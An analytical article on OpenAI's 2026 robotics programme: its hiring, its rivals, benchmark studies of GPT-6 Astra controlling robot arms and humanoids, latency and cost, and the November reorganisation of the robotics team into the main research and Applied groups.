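On 31 May 2026 Altman publicly launched OpenAI Robotics with a call for engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society". Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, noted that the early robots were meant to help skilled workers build infrastructure. Personal robots for everyone would come later. OpenAI was building data centres on a huge scale, so it could be its own first customer and keep all the data its robots recorded there.

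42号电波 counted 27 robotics vacancies at OpenAI by 19 September, up from 11 in May. Several were for designing actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. OpenAI wanted a manager to take this work "from system goals through production readiness" (OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*). Another recruit would run data collection across several sites with "a large managed workforce" supplied by an outside partner (OpenAI's *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*). The company called itself "a growing hardware company" in an advertisement for a supply-chain manager.

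Guy Hoffman, a robotics professor at Cornell University, read all 27 listings for Business Insider and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. He saw hints of a battery-powered mobile robot but couldn't tell whether it would have wheels or legs. OpenAI may not have decided either. In its *Electrical Engineer, Robotics* listing, it told applicants that many of its systems were "still being defined" and gave no production target.

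Altman said OpenAI "will definitely do a humanoid," in remarks that Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* attributes to the Sources podcast. The confirmation was public by early September, though it is sometimes dated to October, when Parvez (2026) covered it in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. Altman's reason was that people had designed the world, including its cars and computers, around their own bodies. IT之家 reported that he expected humanoids to work in industry before entering homes and thought the robot's shape mattered less than its brain. He told Fortune to expect a cool demonstration in 2027.

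Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the robot maker Agility, objected in October that giving a robot a human shape is the easy part. He said the shape may lose its purpose without the matching function and an understanding of the physics behind it. OpenAI hired gear and motor designers, which suggests that its engineers took this problem more seriously than Altman's remark about the brain implies.

### Rivals and their influence

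Unlike OpenAI, Google has left most of the hardware to robot makers it works with, such as Apptronik. According to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Google DeepMind moved from its RT series to Gemini Robotics in early 2025 and used its general-purpose Gemini models both to control movement and to reason about physical scenes. Gemini Robotics 2 added whole-body control in 2026.

Tesla builds the Optimus humanoid itself and said in 2025 that the robot was learning tasks from video of people. Ticong reported in May 2026 that Tesla was preparing production lines. Figure kept development of both Helix and its robots in-house, and planned with the cloud company Nscale to use up to 100,000 GPUs for training. Figure was also counting on a gig-work platform where people generate training data, according to a headline by the technology writer John Koetsier.

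| Company | Source of robot data | Type of model | Who builds the body | Deployments or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teleoperated arms, simulation; video planned | General-purpose models adapted to robots | Partners at first, then OpenAI | About 100 data collectors in January 2026; no robot released |
| Google DeepMind | Teleoperated robots, plus Gemini's general training data | VLA built on Gemini, with a separate reasoning model | Mostly partners | Robot makers testing its models since 2025 |
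| Tesla | Video of people doing tasks; teleoperation | Tesla's own neural networks | Tesla | Production lines in preparation in May 2026 |
| Figure | Teleoperation; gig workers | Helix, its own VLA | Figure | Tests at BMW; up to 100,000 GPUs planned |

OpenAI filed its trademark and advertised for gearbox specialists before Figure left, so Figure's departure can't have started OpenAI's hardware programme. These dates don't fit a simple account in which OpenAI copied Figure, although Koetsier (2026), in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, wrote that OpenAI had "learned the hard way" that it needed its own robots to generate data, and 42号电波 drew a similar parallel. OpenAI might even have influenced Figure, if Adcock saw his supplier preparing to compete with him.

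Figure's exit may still have led OpenAI to expand its plans. It removed the most prominent alternative to building robots in-house, and OpenAI's work on custom actuators in 2026 goes well beyond the three job openings of early 2025. However, OpenAI would have learned much the same lesson about hardware from running its own lab, and Altman did not attribute the expansion to Figure in his public comments about the humanoid.

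The evidence that Google or Tesla prompted OpenAI's return to robotics is weaker still. Gemini Robotics appeared after OpenAI had opened its lab, and Tesla had been working on Optimus for years before OpenAI returned. All of these companies were responding to the same improvements in models and to the same investors. Robotics start-ups had raised more than $6 billion in 2025 by that September, according to Urwin, and Morgan Stanley expected the humanoid market to pass $5 trillion by 2050. Given that much investor interest, OpenAI hardly needed pressure from a particular rival to return.

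1X had the most reason to worry. OpenAI still owned a stake in it, and 1X advertised that NEO, its household robot, used a custom OpenAI model. But Altman was now promising everyone a personal robot. 1X had begun to shift towards industry, with a deal to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, but OpenAI also planned to start with industrial customers.

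## November 2026: folding robotics into the general-purpose models

On 13 November 2026, 166 days after Altman publicly launched OpenAI Robotics, Shao reported that OpenAI had broken up the team. The researchers joined the company's main research group under Mark Chen, its chief research officer. The hardware and applied robotics staff moved to a larger division, Applied, under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI seems to have decided quickly. It had registered a booth at CoRL, a robot-learning conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

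OpenAI confirmed the change but denied that it was retreating from robotics. A spokesperson said the company wanted faster progress and was still committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world. Its job openings partly support this. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 related jobs were open. In September, 42号电波 had counted 27. OpenAI may have filled or withdrawn the others, or Schnurr may have counted differently.

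### A model that could already move robots

OpenAI's researchers began 2026 assuming that the best way to make capable robots was to build on video models such as Sora, the spokesperson told Shao. They changed course because they found that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be used directly on robots.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. The opening summary of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, coding, cybersecurity and science among the model's strengths, but not robotics. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) called the result after five attempts "astonishingly good".

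The improvement over earlier models was sudden. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had succeeded in 0.88% of attempts. Astra succeeded in 22.48%, slightly ahead of the best specialised policy at 19.34%. But on tasks that required precision, Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with 16.75% for the same specialised policy.

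Only ten weeks passed between Astra's launch and Shao's report. OpenAI's staff must have had the model for longer than that, but they still reorganised the team on fairly recent evidence.

### Direct and hybrid control

In direct control, Astra issues the movement commands itself. It receives camera images and readings of the robot's position, and outputs numbers such as a target position and angle for each gripper. Conventional software calculates how the joints must turn to reach the target. The arm moves a short way, Astra receives new images, and the cycle repeats. The software that passes images to the model and commands to the robot is called a harness.

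This differs from a VLA because nobody trains the model further on demonstrations from the robot. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes Astra as working without any robot-specific training. Outsiders can't inspect the model's training data, though, and it may include some of the robot demonstrations OpenAI had been recording since February 2025. If so, the robotics team contributed to the result that made the team redundant.

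In hybrid control, Astra supervises or corrects a trained robot policy or controller. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, proposed the next 50 steps of movement. Astra could let the first one to fifteen run or substitute its own correction of one to five steps. On the RoboDojo tasks tested, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps and Astra the rest. For humanoids, Astra instead gave instructions to a trained controller that handled balance and whole-body movement.

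The case for reorganising is stronger if direct control is enough, because OpenAI can then improve its robots by improving its main model. If hybrid control works better, someone still has to collect demonstrations and train the smaller policy.

### Four scores on one benchmark

The best-known evidence for direct control comes from *Astranomy*, a study Nvidia researchers published on 14 October. They tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, without training it on any of the tasks. According to 宋, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when the researchers called it directly for each action, and 74.8% when they ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept the context of the whole attempt. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard, Lakeside, scored 51%.

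In a second study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team (2026) obtained lower figures with the same model, reporting 57.1% on RoboLab at the standard budget and 69.2% at ten times that budget. The budget limits how many action steps the robot may take, but doesn't directly limit Astra's thinking time. A larger budget extends the same attempt, so the robot has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes. More steps helped because Astra often noticed that a grasp had failed and tried again.

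On most of its other benchmarks, the Joint Research Team let Astra study demonstrations beforehand and write notes and small programs for its own use. This preparation raised success on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. RoboLab has no training demonstrations, so Astra attempted its tasks without them.

The Galbot Team's 49 successes in 50 trials look much better than either study's results, but they cover only ten RoboLab tasks, with five trials each. In most of these tasks, one arm picked up an object and put it in the right place.

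| Study | Conditions | Success on RoboLab |
|---|---|---|
| *Astranomy* | Direct calls to the model | 66.3% |
| *Astranomy* | Codex session that kept its context | 74.8% |
| Joint Research Team | Standard number of steps | 57.1% |
| Joint Research Team | Up to ten times as many steps | 69.2% |
| Galbot Team | Direct control, ten tasks | 98% |
| Galbot Team | Hybrid control, same ten tasks | 92% |

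The gap between 57.1% and 66.3% is harder to explain, since neither figure involves demonstrations or extra steps. A likely cause is the harness, the software around the model. By changing only the harness, Wang and colleagues raised Astra's RoboDojo score from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 (the score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks). The official harness had discarded all but the last two sets of camera images. When the researchers kept the full history and limited each movement to 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds, the score rose to 38.0. Most of the remaining gain came from giving Astra depth estimates and letting it run code to calculate 3D positions.

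We may therefore learn little about Astra itself from a nine-point difference between two laboratories. All four full-benchmark results are above Lakeside's 51%, although the run with ten times the steps is not a fair comparison. OpenAI had good reason to think a general-purpose model could outperform specialised policies on tasks like these. An agent built on its main model could also improve quickly through better software, without new robot data.

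Huxiu reported in October that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had become slightly better than OpenAI's Astra in tests by Nvidia's robotics group. This supports OpenAI's claim that models get better at controlling robots as their general abilities improve. It also means OpenAI can't expect to be the only company whose models can do this.

### Two arms, fingers and real objects

Direct control did much worse on harder tasks. The Galbot Team chose ten tasks from RoboDojo, mostly ones on which π0.5 had done poorly, and ran each five times with each method. Direct control succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts (26%) and hybrid control in 24 (48%). In published results, adjusted to the same mix of tasks, π0.5 alone had a success rate of 15.67%.

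The scores on individual tasks suggest why. Direct control scored 100 out of 100 at sorting objects into categories, where the main difficulty was knowing what belonged where, and hybrid control scored 71. Hybrid control did better on tasks that need coordinated arms and careful contact, scoring 100 to direct control's 40 on folding clothes and 64 to 12 on building a tower. The version of π0.5 that supplied most of the movement had learned from demonstrations of the RoboDojo tasks, so the best results on these two tasks still depended on robot data.

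Hands with fingers were harder still to control. In the Galbot Team's tests on ten tasks with these hands, direct control averaged 16.6 points, π0.5 alone 44.2 and hybrid control 61.6. Sometimes Astra closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. It was also worse at turning an object already in the hand, the skill Dactyl learned in 2018, than policies that researchers had trained for each task by reinforcement learning.

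*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests precise alignment and combined turning and sliding movements. The tasks were kept easy to understand so that failures would come from the movement, not from misunderstanding the instructions. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time without examples. On real robots, it reliably picked things up and put them down, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. Unsafe grips were among the recurring problems.

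Retrying also becomes less useful outside a simulator. The Joint Research Team tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid, and found that it could no longer easily raise its success rate by taking extra steps. Real robots have safety and mechanical limits, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

### 2.8 hours for 30 seconds of walking

Zaremba had warned in 2021 that very large models would be hard to run in real time. The Galbot Team's walking experiment gives a measure of the problem. A run with 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls to Astra, with an average wait of 39.86 seconds for each:

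250 × 39.86 seconds = 9,965 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

9,965 / 30 ≈ 332

Each call covered only 0.12 seconds of movement, and Astra was therefore about 330 times too slow to control the walk in real time. The simulator paused while Astra computed each response, but a real robot can't be paused mid-step. Even with these pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal.

Walking is close to the worst case, because in this test Astra had to describe the body's movements in fine detail. Moving a block on a table is easier because the block usually stays put while the model computes its next action. With hybrid control, a small, fast controller keeps the robot upright while Astra directs where it goes. The Joint Research Team made this work on a real humanoid.

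Slowness is still a serious obstacle to selling robots that do table-top work. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes Astra taking four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. It compares this with a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load a part.

Over 50 RoboDojo attempts with each method, the Galbot Team used 1.132 billion tokens for direct control and 624.8 million for hybrid control. The Joint Research Team's rule of thumb is a dollar per million tokens, since the system has already processed nearly all of the tokens earlier in the same attempt. At that price, direct control cost roughly $23 per attempt and hybrid control roughly $12. Hybrid control also succeeded more often on these tasks, so the gap in cost per success was wider, at roughly $87 for direct control and $26 for hybrid control.

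Prices will fall and models will get faster, but a tenfold speed-up would still leave control of the walking robot 33 times too slow. OpenAI could make a smaller model, or train a fast policy to copy Astra. The main research group would then take on some of the work a robotics team used to do. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, expected robots to need a small model on board anyway in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

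### Losses and "side quests"

OpenAI also had financial reasons to simplify. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Revenue grew by about half, to $10 billion, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI had to convince investors because it was trying to close a new funding round and preparing for a possible share offering in early 2027.

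Shao connects the reorganisation to an instruction to abandon "side quests", which she says Altman gave the company "last year" (2025). Reports from the time name a different executive and a later date. Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story of 16 March 2026 which said that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff about the change at a company-wide meeting. Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, places Simo's remarks in the previous week. The Decoder quotes Simo as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests".

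The phrase therefore came from Simo in March 2026. Altman was involved because he and Chen were reviewing what to cut. There had also been a "code red" in 2025, which the technology analyst Benedict Evans distinguishes from the March instruction in his newsletter (Evans, 2026). Shao may have confused the two.

The most visible cut was Sora. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the video app and its developer API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of computing power when all the leading laboratories were short of it. Heath (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winding down such projects to move resources to coding agents. Seven months later, Astra got its best result in *Astranomy* when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

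Robotics survived this round of cuts. In its March statement on Sora, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI said the research team would continue working on world simulation "to advance robotics". It leased the Richmond warehouse the same month and began hiring publicly for OpenAI Robotics in May.

### Which reason mattered more?

The technical explanation fits the timing better. OpenAI was already losing billions and cutting projects when it expanded the robotics team, but by November Astra could control robots, and several outside groups had measured how well. This explanation is also consistent with where OpenAI sent the researchers. If it had only wanted to save money, it could have stopped the research, as it did in 2020.

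The savings on staff would also have been small. A team of 300 people at $500,000 a year each, probably an overestimate, would cost $37.5 million a quarter, or about 0.3% of the operating loss. OpenAI saves none of that by moving people to other groups. Saving on computing power is a more plausible motive. A separate robotics team would want to train its own large models, whereas OpenAI pays for its general-purpose models whether or not anyone connects them to a robot. Cost pressure made the technical argument more attractive, and may have led executives to act on it before the evidence was complete.

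Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently saw robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this reading, robotics becomes another application of general intelligence, like coding and legal work. The results on sorting and simple pick-and-place tasks support this interpretation, but those on fingers, folding and walking don't yet. People in the robotics industry told 宋 that general-purpose models were helpful but still far from replacing specialised ones.

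According to O'Shei's (2026) summary in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, Russ Tedrake of MIT objected that robotics companies working on factory floors collect data about particular sites and machines that general datasets can't reproduce. Better benchmark scores wouldn't resolve this objection. A general-purpose model may have learned what a gearbox is but not that a particular one sticks when it is cold. The objection is strongest for the jobs that factories pay for, which a robot must do thousands of times with hardly any failures.

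OpenAI could still gather such data. It has kept its hardware staff, and it planned to use its first robots to help build infrastructure. But the people who build the robots now report to Brockman, and those who train the models report to Chen. Failures on the robots will improve the models only if the two groups work closely together, which Adcock had described as difficult in OpenAI's partnership with Figure. It is also unclear what will become of the San Francisco data lab, or of the second lab that OpenAI was planning at the start of the year, according to 凤凰网科技.
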